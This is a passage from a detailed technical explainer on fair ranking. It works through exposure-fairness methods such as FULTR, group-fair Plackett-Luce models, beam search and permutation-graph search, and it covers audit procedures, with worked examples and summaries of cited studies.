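Such noise changes which ranker looks fairest, though not which one has the highest utility on average. FULTR corrects this by subtracting the false-click rate times the group's size from each group's merit. In the example, this gives 1.8 and 0.9, which restores the ratio of 2. To measure the rate, a site can place an obviously irrelevant item at a known rank for a few users. If 5% of users click the item at a rank that half of them see, the false-click rate is 10%. The correction assumes that users make false clicks equally often for both groups.

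### Training FULTR and testing it on simulated clicks

FULTR is trained like Fair-PG-Rank, but with weighted clicks in place of labels and the new disparity in the penalty. It draws 32 rankings per query and estimates the gradient of the squared disparity with the running average described earlier.

Yadav and colleagues tested the method on Microsoft's web-search data and on German Credit. They simulated the clicks, so they knew the true relevances. A weak ranker trained on 1% of the labels produced the logged rankings, and simulated users looked at rank k with probability 1/k. Each query had 20 items, with three relevant in the web data and two in the credit data. The groups in the web data were pages with low and high quality scores, and those in the credit data were loan applicants who did or did not want to buy a radio or television.

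As λ grew, the DCG of Fair-PG-Rank, which treated raw clicks as relevance, fell and its disparity rose. Putting weighted clicks into its ratio constraint did not help, as expected from the argument about division. FULTR brought the disparity close to zero on both datasets, with some loss of DCG. The comparison favours FULTR somewhat, because the test used FULTR's own disparity measure, which is averaged over queries, while Fair-PG-Rank penalises each query separately.

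With 120,000 training clicks, FULTR's trade-off between DCG and disparity was almost identical to that of a ranker trained on the true labels. With 12,000 clicks, weighting the clicks only for utility and not for disparity left DCG about the same, but disparity remained higher even under strong penalties. When the researchers added 10% false clicks, FULTR reached zero disparity with the noise correction but not without it, even with about three times as much data.

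More groups require more data. With seven groups and the strongest penalty, a substantial disparity remained at 4,000 clicks but fell close to zero at 12,000. This matters when combining gender with ethnicity or age, because the smallest groups also supply the fewest clicks.

These experiments confirm that the mathematics works when users behave exactly as the model assumes and the position weights are known. They do not test real users or demographic groups.

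### When one group's relevance is understated

Inverse-propensity weighting corrects for attention but not for prejudice. If one employer in ten never clicks on anyone from group B, the weighted clicks put the relevance of B1 and B2 at 0.9 × 0.88 = 0.792. The merit-proportional target then changes as follows:

| Relevance used for group B | E(A) | E(B) | Ratio | Score gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
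| 0.88 | 0.644 | 0.637 | 1.011 | 0.043 |
| 0.792 | 0.678 | 0.603 | 1.124 | 0.450 |

Group B loses about 5% of its exposure. The score gap in the Plackett-Luce model has to be ten times as large, because scores have only a weak effect on exposure when the page shows everyone. The measured disparity is still zero because the formula uses the same understated merit, so an auditor with the same data would find nothing wrong.

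An error in estimated relevance changes the merit target proportionally, but sorting can magnify the error. If the B candidates' true relevance were 0.90 but was estimated at 0.81, sorting would put them at the bottom instead of the top. Group A would then get 1.75 times as much exposure as group B instead of 0.57 times, while the merit target for this ratio would only rise from 0.99 to 1.10.

If the size of the prejudice is known, a site can correct for it. *The Impact of Group Membership Bias on the Quality and Fairness* (2023) models it as a constant factor by which users underrate one group, so the site can divide by that factor just as it divides by a position weight. In the example, dividing 0.792 by 0.9 restores 0.88. The factor is hard to find because a swap experiment changes a candidate's rank but not their group. A site would need something like showing the same profile under different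 names. The correction also applies only where relevance is objective, as in hiring, and not where people are entitled to personal preferences, as when looking for a roommate.

If nobody knows the factor, one can choose a target that depends less on merit. Using the square root of relevance as merit reduces the ratio that results from the understated value from 1.124 to 1.060. Equal mean exposure removes the dependence on merit but lowers ranking quality, as described earlier.

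### Treating merit as uncertain

*Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* starts from the observation that nobody ever sees merit itself. Grades, reviews and clicks are only evidence, and the designer should turn them into a probability distribution over the merits of all items. A ranking policy is φ-fair, for a φ between 0 and 1, if for every item i and every k

P(i is ranked in the top k) ≥ φ · P(i is truly among the k best)

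For φ = 1, a simple method is Thompson sampling, which draws a possible merit for each item from the distribution and sorts the items by the drawn values. Suppose the relevance estimates for A1 and B1 are 0.89 and 0.88, with independent, normally distributed errors that each have a standard deviation of 0.05. A1 has a 56% probability of being the better candidate, so it should come first 56% of the time, whereas sorting by the estimates would always put it first.

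A Plackett-Luce ranker is a special case that adds Gumbel noise to the scores and sorts by the result. It is fully fair in this sense if the noise correctly describes the uncertainty about merit, but the noise has the same spread for every item. If a site has data on 2,000 careers like A1's and only 20 like B1's, its estimate for B1 should be less certain. The site can represent that difference by drawing each candidate's merit from a separate distribution, but not with one score per candidate.

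Accounting for uncertainty does not by itself remove bias. If B1's estimate were understated at 0.792, with the same standard deviation, B1 would come first only 8% of the time. The authors acknowledge that a distribution biased against a group leads to rankings that are unfair to it. They respond that judgments about bias belong in the distribution, where others can inspect and dispute them. For example, an admissions officer who thinks tutoring raises wealthy applicants' test scores should state what a given score implies about an applicant of given wealth, instead of subtracting points by rule of thumb.

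They also argue that the definition gives a site a reason to learn more about a group it knows little about. For example, suppose a site recommends one person per job. It knows that a majority candidate has merit 1, and that one of ten minority candidates is slightly better while the other nine have no merit, but it cannot tell which of the ten is the better one. A site that only maximizes utility always recommends the majority candidate and loses almost nothing. A fully fair site must choose one of the ten minority candidates at random, which lowers its expected utility to about 0.1, so it has much to gain from identifying the best one.

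In the same example, full fairness would give nine in ten employers a candidate without merit, and the well-qualified majority candidate would never appear. Lowering φ reduces this loss of usefulness, and a linear programme can find the most useful policy for any given φ.

In their own tests, the researchers ranked sets of 40 films by average rating, using only a tenth of the available ratings. Full fairness lowered NDCG, a measure of ranking quality, by less than one percentage point, and by at most 2% in the most extreme settings. They also built a paper recommender for the 2020 KDD conference. Of the participants who used it, 213 received papers sorted by estimated relevance and 248 received rankings from Thompson sampling. Sampling roughly halved the number of papers in the lowest tier of exposure and reduced the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, from 0.330 to 0.300.

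Users in both groups looked at about 10.8 pages of recommendations. Those with sampled rankings read fewer abstracts on average (2.7, compared with 3.7 in the other group) but saved more bookmarks. None of the differences were statistically significant, but the experiment had too few users to rule out a noticeable loss. Neither test involved demographic groups, so the benefit for a group with poor data remains theoretical.

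### Training without complete group labels

The ranker needs group labels only during training, to compute the penalty that compares group averages. Leaving groups out altogether is not a solution, because in the FULTR experiments a ranker trained without the group attribute or a penalty did not share exposure in proportion to merit.

*AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey, lists privacy rules, data protection laws and people's unwillingness to disclose as the main reasons why labels are missing. A common workaround is to infer them, for instance gender from first names. If a share p of the people labelled A really belong to group A, a share q of those labelled B really belong to group B, and the errors have nothing to do with exposure, then

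measured gap = (p + q − 1) · true gap

With p = q = 0.9, the true gap of 0.113 between our two groups shrinks to a measured 0.090, so the ranker looks fairer than it is. A true gap of zero still measures as zero. Random label errors therefore weaken the penalty without changing its target, at least for equal exposure, and a larger λ can compensate. But a fixed limit on disparity becomes too lenient. Labels that are right 95% of the time, as in the LinkedIn audit, would hide about a tenth of a gap.

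Errors that depend on rank do more damage. The earlier policy gives B1 an exposure of 0.850, B2 0.431, and A1 and A2 0.640 each, so the group means are equal. If a classifier mislabels B1 as a member of group A, perhaps because senior people in its training data were mostly from that group, the measured means become 0.710 for group A and 0.431 for group B. Training would then correct for a gap that does not exist. Missing labels can instead make group B look overexposed. If B1 discloses their group and B2 does not, group B's measured mean is 0.850.

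If people's decision to disclose their group is unrelated to their rank, the penalty can use only those who disclosed, because the mean over a random sample of a group is a noisier but unbiased estimate of the group's mean. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025), which does not deal with ranking, finds that missing labels can change both the reported disparities and the choice of remedy. It suggests repeating the audit with complete labels and different random seeds to see how much the results vary when no labels are missing. A site with one fully labelled dataset could make the same comparison for a ranker by deleting some labels and retraining.

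### Estimating group shares without knowing individuals

For an audit, it can be enough to know how many people in the top results belong to each group. Counting a classifier's labels often gives the wrong number. Suppose 10% of the people in the top results are women, and the classifier recognizes 80% of women but also labels 10% of men as women. It then counts 0.08 + 0.09 = 17% women. If we know the two rates, we can solve for the true share:

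share = (counted share − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate) = (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.10

The classifier's error rates may differ from query to query, because the people who match "nurse" are not a random sample of all users. In *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness*, Jaenich, Moreo and colleagues (2025) therefore estimate the rates separately for each query. They use the same search engine to run the query on a pool of items with known labels, and observe how the classifier behaves on the items returned. Their best method compares the full distribution of the classifier's predicted probabilities instead of only two error rates.

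They tested this on 97 queries over 6.5 million Wikipedia articles, with 10,000 labelled articles in the pool. The fairness measure was the divergence between the groups' shares in the top 50 to 1,000 results and their shares among all relevant articles. This is the average error in that measure:

| Attribute of the article | Counting predicted labels | Correction for each query |
|---|---|---|
| Geographic location | 0.212 | 0.132 |
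| Gender | 0.068 | 0.037 |
| Age of the topic | 0.173 | 0.129 |

The correction took only milliseconds per query. When the researchers reduced each attribute to two groups and used a simpler measure, the correction's advantage over counting was no longer statistically significant. For gender, the errors were 0.011 with the correction and 0.014 with counting. Counting may therefore be adequate when there are two groups and a good classifier.

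A group's total exposure can also be calculated from group shares, because it is a weighted sum of the group's expected numbers in the top 1, the top 2 and so on. But the estimates generally got worse for shorter lists, and the smallest cut-off in the experiments was 50, while a page of job candidates may show ten or 25. Jaenich and colleagues also provide no confidence intervals, and they expect the method to be difficult to build into ranker training. A training penalty has to raise or lower each person's score, and knowing only how many people belong to a group is not enough for that, so for now the method is better suited to checking rankers than to training them.

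### How far score errors can move exposure

Errors in clicks, relevances and group labels all lead to errors in scores. The bound by Taturyan and colleagues, mentioned earlier, limits how much these score errors can change exposure in a Plackett-Luce model. If the position weights add up to 1, the changes in exposure across m items add up to at most √(m − 1) times the largest score error.

The proof compares the probabilities of whole rankings. A ranking of m items takes m − 1 random draws, since only one item is left for the last place. If no score is off by more than δ, each draw adds at most δ²/2 to the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The total is therefore at most (m − 1) · δ²/2, and Pinsker's inequality turns this into the limit above.

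With 100 items, the bound is 9.95 times the largest score error. The sum of the changes can never exceed 2, because both sets of exposures add up to 1. Once a single score is off by more than 0.201, the bound therefore allows every possible outcome. In the four-candidate example, understating group B's relevance by a tenth already moved the two groups' scores by about 0.20 each, in opposite directions. To see what such an error might really do, take 100 equally strong candidates, 50 in each group, and raise all A scores by 0.2 while lowering all B scores by 0.2:

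| Page | Bound | Actual sum of changes |
|---|---|---|
| Shows all 100, logarithmic weights | 1.99 | 0.04 |
| Shows the top ten, logarithmic weights | 1.99 | 0.19 |

Other patterns of errors could have a larger effect, but the bound is clearly far too loose to certify a ranker. It is loose partly because it counts every draw, even those for ranks that nobody sees. If the page shows only K items, the same proof with K draws gives a bound of √K · δ, or 0.63 for the top ten.

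The bound is still useful in theory because it guarantees that the exposures approach their correct values as the scores do. For a particular site, it is more informative to change the scores by plausible amounts, such as by adding a constant to one group's scores, and recompute the exposures.

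## When every single ranking must be fair

If all four candidates have the same score, the two groups get equal exposure on average, but not in any single ranking. The patterns A A B B and B B A A each come up one time in six, so one group holds both top places in a third of searches. If the page shows only two candidates, the other group does not appear at all in those searches.

Larger pages have the same problem. Suppose 100 equally strong candidates include 20 from a minority, and a page shows ten of them. Pages have two minority candidates on average, but 9.5% of pages have none.

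The methods so far aim for fairness in expectation (ex-ante fairness), which holds on average over the rankings drawn. Fairness in each ranking (ex-post fairness) must hold in every ranking that can be drawn. *Randomized Online Fair Division* (2026), which is about dividing goods, also describes an intermediate notion that measures the fairness of each outcome and then averages the results. With four equal scores, the gap between the groups' mean exposures averages 0 over the rankings, but its average absolute size is 0.240 and its largest is 0.350.

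Randomness does not make it easier to be fair in each ranking. The same paper proves, for its own setting, that if every possible outcome of a random procedure meets a standard, a procedure without randomness can meet it too, because a site could pick one of the permitted rankings and always show it. Randomness is still useful for sharing the top positions among people over many searches.

### One search or thousands

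Fairness on average is enough when the same people appear in many comparable searches. For example, a seller whose product appears in thousands of searches has little reason to care about any one of them. With equal scores, the exposure gap between the groups has a standard deviation of 0.254 in a single ranking. For the average gap over 100 searches, it falls to 0.025, about 4% of a candidate's exposure.

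Fairness averaged over many rankings may not be enough for an employer who fills one vacancy from one shortlist, especially if a law or company policy applies to every shortlist. *Optimizing Group-Fair Plackett-Luce Ranking Models for Relevance and Ex-Post Fairness* (Gorantla, Bhansali and colleagues, 2023) describes a recruiting site that flips a coin and then shows ten candidates from one group or ten from the other. Each group gets five places on average, but no recruiter sees a mixed list.

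A single balanced list is not enough either if many employers see it. Gorantla, Deshpande and Louis (2022), in *Sampling Ex-Post Group-Fair Rankings*, imagine several companies with similar vacancies that use the same recruitment system. If the system always shows the same list, a group in the lower half of that list is in the lower half at every company, even if it has its full share of places.

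A lottery over rankings that each meet the limits can solve both problems. In *Maxmin-Fair Ranking*, García-Soriano and Bonchi (2021) give an example with four men and four women, in which the men mostly rank higher by relevance. For every k from 3 up, the top k must include at least k/2 people of each gender, rounded down. The best single ranking moves one man down two places and another down one, while the other two men lose nothing. With a lottery over four permitted rankings, each man loses 0.75 places on average, although one of the rankings printed in the paper needs its last two people swapped to give this figure. They argue that a lottery makes the procedure fair even for a one-off selection such as university admissions, and that the organisers can publish the rankings and their probabilities before drawing one in public.

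For our four candidates, a site could show the patterns A B B A and B A A B equally often and shuffle the candidates within each group. Every ranking would then have a gap of 0.150, the smallest possible, and every candidate would still have an expected exposure of 0.640. A Plackett-Luce model can't do this, because with equal scores it also draws the other four patterns.

### Fixing the pattern of groups first

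An ordinary Plackett-Luce model with finite scores cannot guarantee that every ranking is fair, because it gives every order some chance. One could draw rankings until a permitted one appears. Suppose one group has two items of strength 2, the other has two items of strength 1, and a page of two must show one item from each group. Then 60% of draws would pass. But with many groups and tight limits, finding a permitted ranking may take an enormous number of draws.

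Gorantla, Bhansali and colleagues therefore choose the pattern of groups before they choose the people. For each group, someone sets a lower limit L and an upper limit U on its number of places in the top K. The group-fair Plackett-Luce model then draws a ranking as follows:

1. Choose how many places each group gets, with equal chances for all combinations that respect the limits and add up to K.
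2. Arrange the group labels in random order. This gives a pattern such as A B B A.
3. Fill each group's places from the top with a Plackett-Luce draw among that group's members only.

If μ(g) is the probability of the pattern g, the probability of a ranking r with that pattern is

P(r) = μ(g) · Πₖ w(rₖ) / (total strength of the members of rₖ's group not yet placed), for k = 1 to K

For two groups, the first step just draws a whole number. If each group must have between three and seven of ten places, group A gets 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7 places with a chance of 1/5 each. For more groups, a program first counts the combinations. Let D(k, i) be the number of ways in which the first i groups can fill k places. Then

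D(k, i) = Σ D(k − x, i − 1), for x = Lᵢ to Uᵢ

starting from D(0, 0) = 1 and D(k, 0) = 0 for any other k. The program then works backwards from the last group and gives it x places with a chance of D(K − x, i − 1) / D(K, i). It repeats this for the next group with the places that remain.

The first two steps come from the 2022 paper. It argues for giving each permitted combination an equal chance because comparisons between groups may be unreliable, which leaves no good reason to prefer one combination to another. The random arrangement prevents a group from getting its full number of places but always at the bottom. It also keeps a group's chance of holding any given rank between L/K and U/K, which no fixed list can do unless the limits are very loose.

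### One place per group on a page of two

Suppose the page shows two candidates and each group must have exactly one place, so L = U = 1 for both groups. The only patterns are A B and B A, each with a chance of 1/2:

| | Ordinary model, equal strengths | Ordinary model, strengths 2, 2, 1, 1 | Group-fair model, strengths 2, 2, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A A | 16.7% | 33.3% | 0% |
| A B | 33.3% | 33.3% | 50% |
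| B A | 33.3% | 26.7% | 50% |
| B B | 16.7% | 6.7% | 0% |
| Mean exposure, group A | 0.408 | 0.523 | 0.408 |
| Mean exposure, group B | 0.408 | 0.293 | 0.408 |

The A candidates are still twice as strong as the B candidates, but this no longer has any effect because strengths now matter only within a group. If A1 had a strength of 3 and A2 a strength of 1, A1 would take group A's place three times out of four and get an exposure of 0.612, while A2 would get 0.204.

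The gradient is simple for the same reason. The scores don't affect the pattern, so for any pattern the utility is a sum with one term per group. Each term is the utility of an ordinary Plackett-Luce model whose ranks are the places assigned to that group. The training program therefore draws M patterns, fills each one once, applies PL-Rank-3 to each group separately and averages the results.

For example, give A1 a relevance of 0.92 and A2 a relevance of 0.86, with equal strengths. Group A's place has an average weight of 0.815, so the derivative of utility with respect to A1's score is

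0.815 × 1/2 × 1/2 × (0.92 − 0.86) = 0.012

It is positive as long as A1 is more relevant than A2. Training for utility therefore pushes the two scores apart until A1 takes nearly every place that group A gets. The limits do not prevent this because they protect the group as a whole, not A2 individually.

### Results with biased labels

Gorantla, Bhansali and colleagues tested the model on film ratings from MovieLens, on German Credit and on US home-loan data from two states. They set the limits a few percentage points above and below each group's share of the data. On German Credit, this means about five or six women on a list of 20. The table also gives average running times in seconds:

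| Data | Group of interest | Places K | Group-fair model | PL-Rank-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, five genres | Crime films, 12% | 10 | 4,285 | 118 |
| German Credit | Women, 26% | 20 | 3,008 | 59 |
| Home loans, Alaska | Women, 29% | 25 | 1,528 | 50 |
| Home loans, Connecticut | Women, 33% | 25 | 7,850 | 673 |

The experiments simulated prejudice by multiplying the relevance labels of disadvantaged groups by a factor between 0 and 1 before training, and measured NDCG with the true labels. An ordinary ranker trained with PL-Rank-3 pushed these groups towards the bottom of the list. The group-fair model had a higher NDCG than that ranker, and almost the same NDCG as an ordinary ranker trained on the true labels. It also nearly always did better than methods that train an ordinary ranker and then repair its lists, including LinkedIn's 2019 re-ranking method. Without added prejudice,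 the fairness limits did not noticeably reduce NDCG.

However, the test suits the method, because multiplying every label in a group by the same factor doesn't change who is best within the group, and the group-fair model never compares people from different groups. In the example, halving the relevances of A1 and A2 would halve the gradient but leave its direction the same. Prejudice that affects some members of a group more than others would be harder to correct. The Alaska data are also a weak test of the limits, because no query has more than 25 people and the list has 25 places, so everyone appears anyway. Any difference must come from how the model spreads the groups over the ranks.

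The model took between 12 and 51 times as long as PL-Rank-3, mostly because of the time spent drawing patterns. Much of that time looks avoidable. The table of combinations depends only on the limits, so a program can build it once and reuse it for every draw.

*Optimizing Learning-to-Rank Models for Ex-Post Fair Relevance* (Gorantla, Bhansali and colleagues, 2024) reports similar advantages on MovieLens and on data from the lending site Kiva.

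### What the limits cost

When A1 and A2 have relevance 0.89 and B1 and B2 have relevance 0.88, reserving one of two places for each group lowers DCG by 0.6% compared with showing A1 and A2. If the relevance of B1 and B2 were 0.44, the loss would be 25%. Most of that loss comes from the limits, since always putting the A candidate first would still lower DCG by 20%. The rest comes from ignoring the scores when choosing the pattern.

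The site also loses fine control over exposure. In the group-fair model, a group's total exposure is

(average number of places for the group / K) × (v₁ + … + v_K)

and the scores do not appear in it. On a page of ten with two groups of the same size, limits of three to seven places each give equal exposure. The next possible step is to give group A four to seven places and group B three to six, which raises the ratio to 5.5 / 4.5 = 1.22. The merit target of 1.011 lies between these two settings.

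One remedy is to give the permitted patterns unequal probabilities. The gradient only requires that these probabilities do not depend on the scores. On the page of two, putting group A first in 51.2% of searches gives a ratio of 1.011, and every page still has one candidate from each group. But when each group has one place, no set of probabilities can raise the ratio above 1.58.

### One score cannot adapt to the rest of the list

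Instead of setting hard limits, one can penalise the disparity of each ranking and accept some loss of fairness in return for utility. *Scoring Is Not Enough*, by Singh and colleagues, examines how well a scoring model can do this. For a single ranking, let V be the absolute difference between the two groups' mean expected clicks. The aim is to maximise the average over queries of

α · U − (1 − α) · V

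where U is the utility and α, between 0 and 1, is the importance of utility. Each query brings a list of m items drawn at random from a common collection. The scoring function may depend on each item's true relevance and group, and on how often each kind of item occurs, but it must be fixed before the lists arrive.

Both theorems assume that position weights never increase with rank and that the sums v₁ + vₘ, v₂ + vₘ₋₁ and so on are not all equal. Logarithmic weights meet the second condition, since for four ranks the sums are 1.431 and 1.131. Weights that decrease linearly fail it because their sums are all equal.

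- **Theorem 1.** For every α below 1, some collection of items exists for which no fixed scoring function reaches the best possible average.
- **Theorem 2.** The same is true if the score of each item is random and independent of the others, as in a Plackett-Luce model, provided one measures V in each ranking before averaging.

The proof uses items that all have the same relevance, so that every order has the same utility and only fairness matters. We can follow it with lists of four in which every candidate has a relevance of 1. Suppose half the lists have one A candidate and three B candidates, and the other half have three A candidates and one B candidate. The disparity depends only on where the candidate without a fellow group member stands:

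| Rank of the lone candidate | Disparity V |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.479 |
| 2 | 0.013 |
| 3 | 0.187 |
| 4 | 0.280 |

A fixed scoring function gives all A candidates one score and all B candidates another. If A scores higher, the disparity is 0.479 in lists with a lone A candidate, who comes first, and 0.280 in lists with a lone B candidate, who comes last. Scoring B higher lowers the disparity in the first kind of list but raises it in the second, and the average is 0.380 either way.

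Random scores only partly reduce the disparity. A Plackett-Luce model with equal strengths has an average disparity of 0.240, and no other pair of strengths for the two groups gives a lower average. A ranker that uses the whole list can always put the lone candidate second, which gives a disparity of 0.013.

Singh and colleagues prove Theorem 2 in general by comparing a random scorer with a modified version that behaves the same way almost all the time. For some lists, the original scorer occasionally puts one whole group above the other when the reverse would be fairer. The modified version reverses the order only in those cases, which lowers its average disparity.

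The possible loss shrinks as utility matters more. For lists of nine equally relevant items, the best fixed scoring function in the simulation fell short of the optimum by about 0.30 · (1 − α). When one group was much more relevant than the other, the loss vanished because utility determined the order.

### Why this does not contradict the earlier result

We proved earlier that a Plackett-Luce model can approach any feasible allocation of average exposure. That result applies to a single query, where we can give each candidate any score, whereas Singh and colleagues' theorems apply to one scoring function shared by many lists.

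If its scores can be set freely for each query, a Plackett-Luce model can also approach the best trade-off when disparity is measured in every ranking. The value of a mixture of orders is a weighted mean of their individual values, so at least one single order is as good as any mixture. The model can approach that order by spacing the scores far apart. For the list with one A candidate, scores of 30 for B1, 20 for A1, 10 for B2 and 0 for B3 almost always produce the order B1, A1, B2, B3, with a disparity of 0.013. A shared scoring function can't do this because B1, B2 and B3 are the same kind of item and must have the same score.

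How one measures disparity also matters. If one averages over rankings first, as Fair-PG-Rank does, equal scores give zero disparity in every list in the example.

This does not prove that shared scores are always good enough for average exposure. Singh and colleagues also tested disparity averaged across queries, and found that the best fixed scoring function did worse than a linear programme, with a trade-off value of 6.47 rather than 6.61 at α = 0.5. At α = 0.8 and 0.9, however, the value they report for the linear programme is slightly below that of the best scoring function, which is impossible for a true optimum, so the exact size of the shortfall is uncertain. They did not include Plackett-Luce models in the comparison.

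The theorems also don't cover neural networks that take the whole list as input, because these can change B1's score depending on who else is on the list.

### Greedy search and beam search

A site can also estimate relevance first and then build each list with fairness in mind. Singh and colleagues use a greedy method:

1. Sort each group by relevance.
2. For the next rank, try the best remaining member of each group.
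3. Keep whichever gives the better trade-off for the list so far, and repeat until the list is full.

The greedy method takes little more time than sorting, but the best choice at one rank can make the full ranking worse overall. Suppose groups A and B each have three candidates, all with a relevance of 1, and only fairness matters. If the greedy method starts with a B candidate, it builds B A A B A B, with a disparity of 0.090. The best order is B A A A B B, with a disparity of 0.060. The greedy method misses it because a third A candidate in a row looks unfair at rank 4, before the last two B candidates are placed.

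Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partial lists. At each rank, it extends each list with the best remaining member of each group and keeps only the most promising results. In this example, it finds the best order with six partial lists but not with four.

Both methods normally return one fixed list. If the same search is run often, the same people will be at the bottom every time, so a site should alternate between equally good lists where they exist.

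### Four tests against Plackett-Luce rankers

The synthetic test used five types of item with relevances from 1 to 5, alternating between the two groups. Singh and colleagues drew 50,000 training lists of eight items each, with repeated types allowed. Lists of eight are short enough to find the best order by trying every possible one.

The Plackett-Luce ranker stayed well below the best possible trade-offs. The greedy method came close to them when α was above 0.5, and beam search with four partial lists also came close when fairness mattered more. The Plackett-Luce ranker did about as well as the best of the 120 possible fixed orders of the five types, which the researchers take as evidence that its training had converged. This evidence is not conclusive, because random scores can be better than fixed ones, as in the list-of-four example.

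The test on real data used COMPAS, a dataset of 4,534 US criminal defendants with scores for their risk of violence. It treated the score as relevance and compared African-American and Caucasian defendants in lists of ten. When α was at least 0.2, greedy search and beam search matched or beat the Plackett-Luce ranker on both utility and fairness, and the three methods converged as α approached 1. Below 0.2, the Plackett-Luce ranker lowered disparity but lost utility, while beam search had both high utility and low disparity.

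This comparison somewhat favors the search methods, because they used relevances from boosted decision trees, which can learn more complicated patterns than the Plackett-Luce ranker's linear model. The MovieLens results suggest that this matters, since the search methods did about as well as the Plackett-Luce ranker with relevances from a linear model and better only with boosted trees. On German Credit, however, they were clearly better even with a simple logistic regression. Also, a high rank on the COMPAS list marks someone as dangerous, so the test provides little evidence about sharing out an advantage such as a job interview.

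The synthetic test is the best evidence that scoring itself causes a loss, because relevance is known in that test. The tests on real data show that estimating relevance and then searching for a good list can work well, but they don't separate the effect of the search from the effect of the relevance model.

### Permutation-graph search for a few repetitions

Many queries are searched more than once but fewer than thousands of times. For these, *Probabilistic Permutation Graph Search* (Vardasbi, Sarvi and de Rijke, 2022) replaces the Plackett-Luce model with a reference order and, for each pair of items, a probability that the two swap places. A list of 20 items has 190 such probabilities instead of 20 scores. The program samples orders, adjusts the probabilities with policy gradients, and updates the reference to the best order found so far. A site that needs only one list can show the reference,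 whereas sorting by Plackett-Luce scores may not give the best order found during training.

For a query that occurs four times, the method searches for all four lists together, so an item ranked low in one list can rank higher in another. An engineer can also forbid particular swaps by setting their probabilities to zero, for example to keep each group's members in order of relevance.

Vardasbi and colleagues tested permutation-graph search on web search and academic search. When the target was equal exposure for equal relevance, a single list from this method was fairer than 32 rankings from a Plackett-Luce model. When the target was exposure in proportion to merit, the method needed four repetitions to settle, while Plackett-Luce needed eight.

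The quality of the relevance estimates mattered more than the choice between the two methods. These are the results for four repetitions on the web-search data, where a ratio of 1 means that exposure is proportional to merit:

| Method | Ratio, estimated relevance | Ratio, true relevance | NDCG@10, true relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting by relevance | 1.824 | 1.548 | 1.000 |
| Plackett-Luce | 1.885 | 1.429 | 0.810 |
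| Permutation graph, order within groups fixed | 1.913 | 1.313 | 0.950 |

With estimated relevance, both methods produced slightly less fair rankings than sorting did. With true relevance, both improved fairness, and permutation-graph search lost much less utility. It suits frequent queries for which a site has enough clicks to estimate relevance well. However, its probabilities apply to only one list, so the site must rerun the search for every new query, whereas a trained scoring model can rank new candidates immediately.

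## Checking a trained ranker and its effects

A ranker that met its exposure target in training may still miss it on new queries, which an audit can detect. Testing whether more exposure leads to more jobs requires a separate experiment with employers.

### An audit procedure

An auditor with access to the system can proceed as follows:

1. Write down the position weights, the page length, the groups, the target and the largest acceptable gap before looking at any results.
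2. Draw a random sample of queries that played no part in training.
3. For each query, collect about 100 rankings from the system that users see, not just from the scoring model.
4. For each query, calculate both groups' mean exposure and how far the gap between them is from the target, keeping the sign.
5. Average the gaps over queries, and base the confidence interval on how much they vary from query to query.
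6. Report the expected NDCG of the same rankings beside the gap, together with the NDCG of a uniform shuffle.

The weights come first because changing only the weights can make the same ranker look nearly equal or strongly biased. The third step matters because other software can undo the randomness. If a cache stores one draw and serves it to every employer for a day, the ranking is fixed for that day, whatever the model's probabilities.

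Suppose an audit covers 200 queries with 100 rankings each and finds an average gap of 0.020. The standard deviation of the gap is 0.24 between single rankings of the same query, and the standard deviation of the true gap is 0.10 between queries. The 95% confidence interval is then 0.020 ± 0.014. An auditor who treated the 20,000 rankings as independent would report ± 0.004, which is far too narrow. Using four times as many queries would halve the correct interval, while drawing ten times as many rankings per query would barely narrow it.

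If the largest acceptable gap is 0.03, this ranker has not passed yet, because the interval reaches 0.034. With 800 queries and the same average, the interval would run from 0.013 to 0.027 and the ranker would pass. Requiring the whole interval to lie within the limit is safer than testing whether the gap differs significantly from zero, because almost any ranker would pass the significance test in a small, imprecise audit.

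The uniform shuffle provides a baseline for NDCG. If one candidate has a relevance of 0.9 and three have 0.1, a shuffle that ignores relevance still has an expected NDCG of 0.73. A ranker with low disparity and an NDCG of 0.75 has therefore achieved its fairness mostly by ignoring relevance. A high NDCG, however, does not show that a ranker is fair. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) points out that a hiring ranker can score well on average while systematically placing one group lower.

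### Splitting the error into disparity and relevance

Diaz and colleagues combine fairness and usefulness in one measure. Let E be the list of the items' expected exposures and E* their targets under the principle of equal exposure for equal relevance. The squared error splits into three parts:

Σ (E(i) − E*(i))² = Σ E(i)² − 2 · Σ E(i) · E*(i) + Σ E*(i)²

The first sum is the disparity, which is large when a few items get most of the exposure. The second is the relevance term, which is large when exposure goes to relevant items. The third does not depend on the ranker.

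Suppose that A1 and B1 are relevant and A2 and B2 are not. With logarithmic weights, the targets are 0.815 for the relevant candidates and 0.465 for the others:

| Policy | Disparity | Relevance term | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A1, B1, A2, B2 | 1.834 | 1.763 | 0.071 |
| Ideal: shuffle within each grade | 1.763 | 1.763 | 0 |
| Plackett-Luce, relevant candidates 16 times as strong | 1.734 | 1.748 | 0.002 |
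| Plackett-Luce, relevant candidates twice as strong | 1.653 | 1.680 | 0.056 |
| All orders equally likely | 1.640 | 1.640 | 0.123 |

The uniform shuffle has the lowest disparity and the largest error, so low disparity alone is not evidence of fairness. For groups, one adds up the exposures within each group before squaring.

As the temperature of a Plackett-Luce ranker changes, its disparity and relevance trace a curve from the uniform shuffle to the sorted order. Diaz and colleagues use the area under this curve to compare rankers. They tested it on film recommendations and on 440 sets of results that research groups submitted to a 2004 search evaluation. Plackett-Luce sampling gave higher relevance than randomly swapping pairs of documents at every level of disparity. A standard measure applied to the original fixed rankings cannot detect this difference, because both methods start from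 the same order.

They also trained neural networks on web-search data, using three ranges of PageRank, a measure of a page's importance, in place of demographic groups. The area under the group curve was 0.112 for a network trained to predict relevance, 0.141 for one trained on individual exposure and 0.178 for one trained on group exposure, so training directly on group exposure clearly helped. But the area also includes temperatures that no site would use, so an auditor should report the point on the curve where the site operates.

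Diaz and colleagues found that 50 rankings per query were enough. That may be too few for the disparity term near the random end of the curve, because its estimate is biased upward, like that of a squared gap. For a uniform shuffle of 100 documents with weights that halve at each rank, the true disparity is 0.04, but the average estimate from 50 rankings is 0.066. Using two separate batches of rankings removes the bias here too.

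### How an unfair ranker can pass

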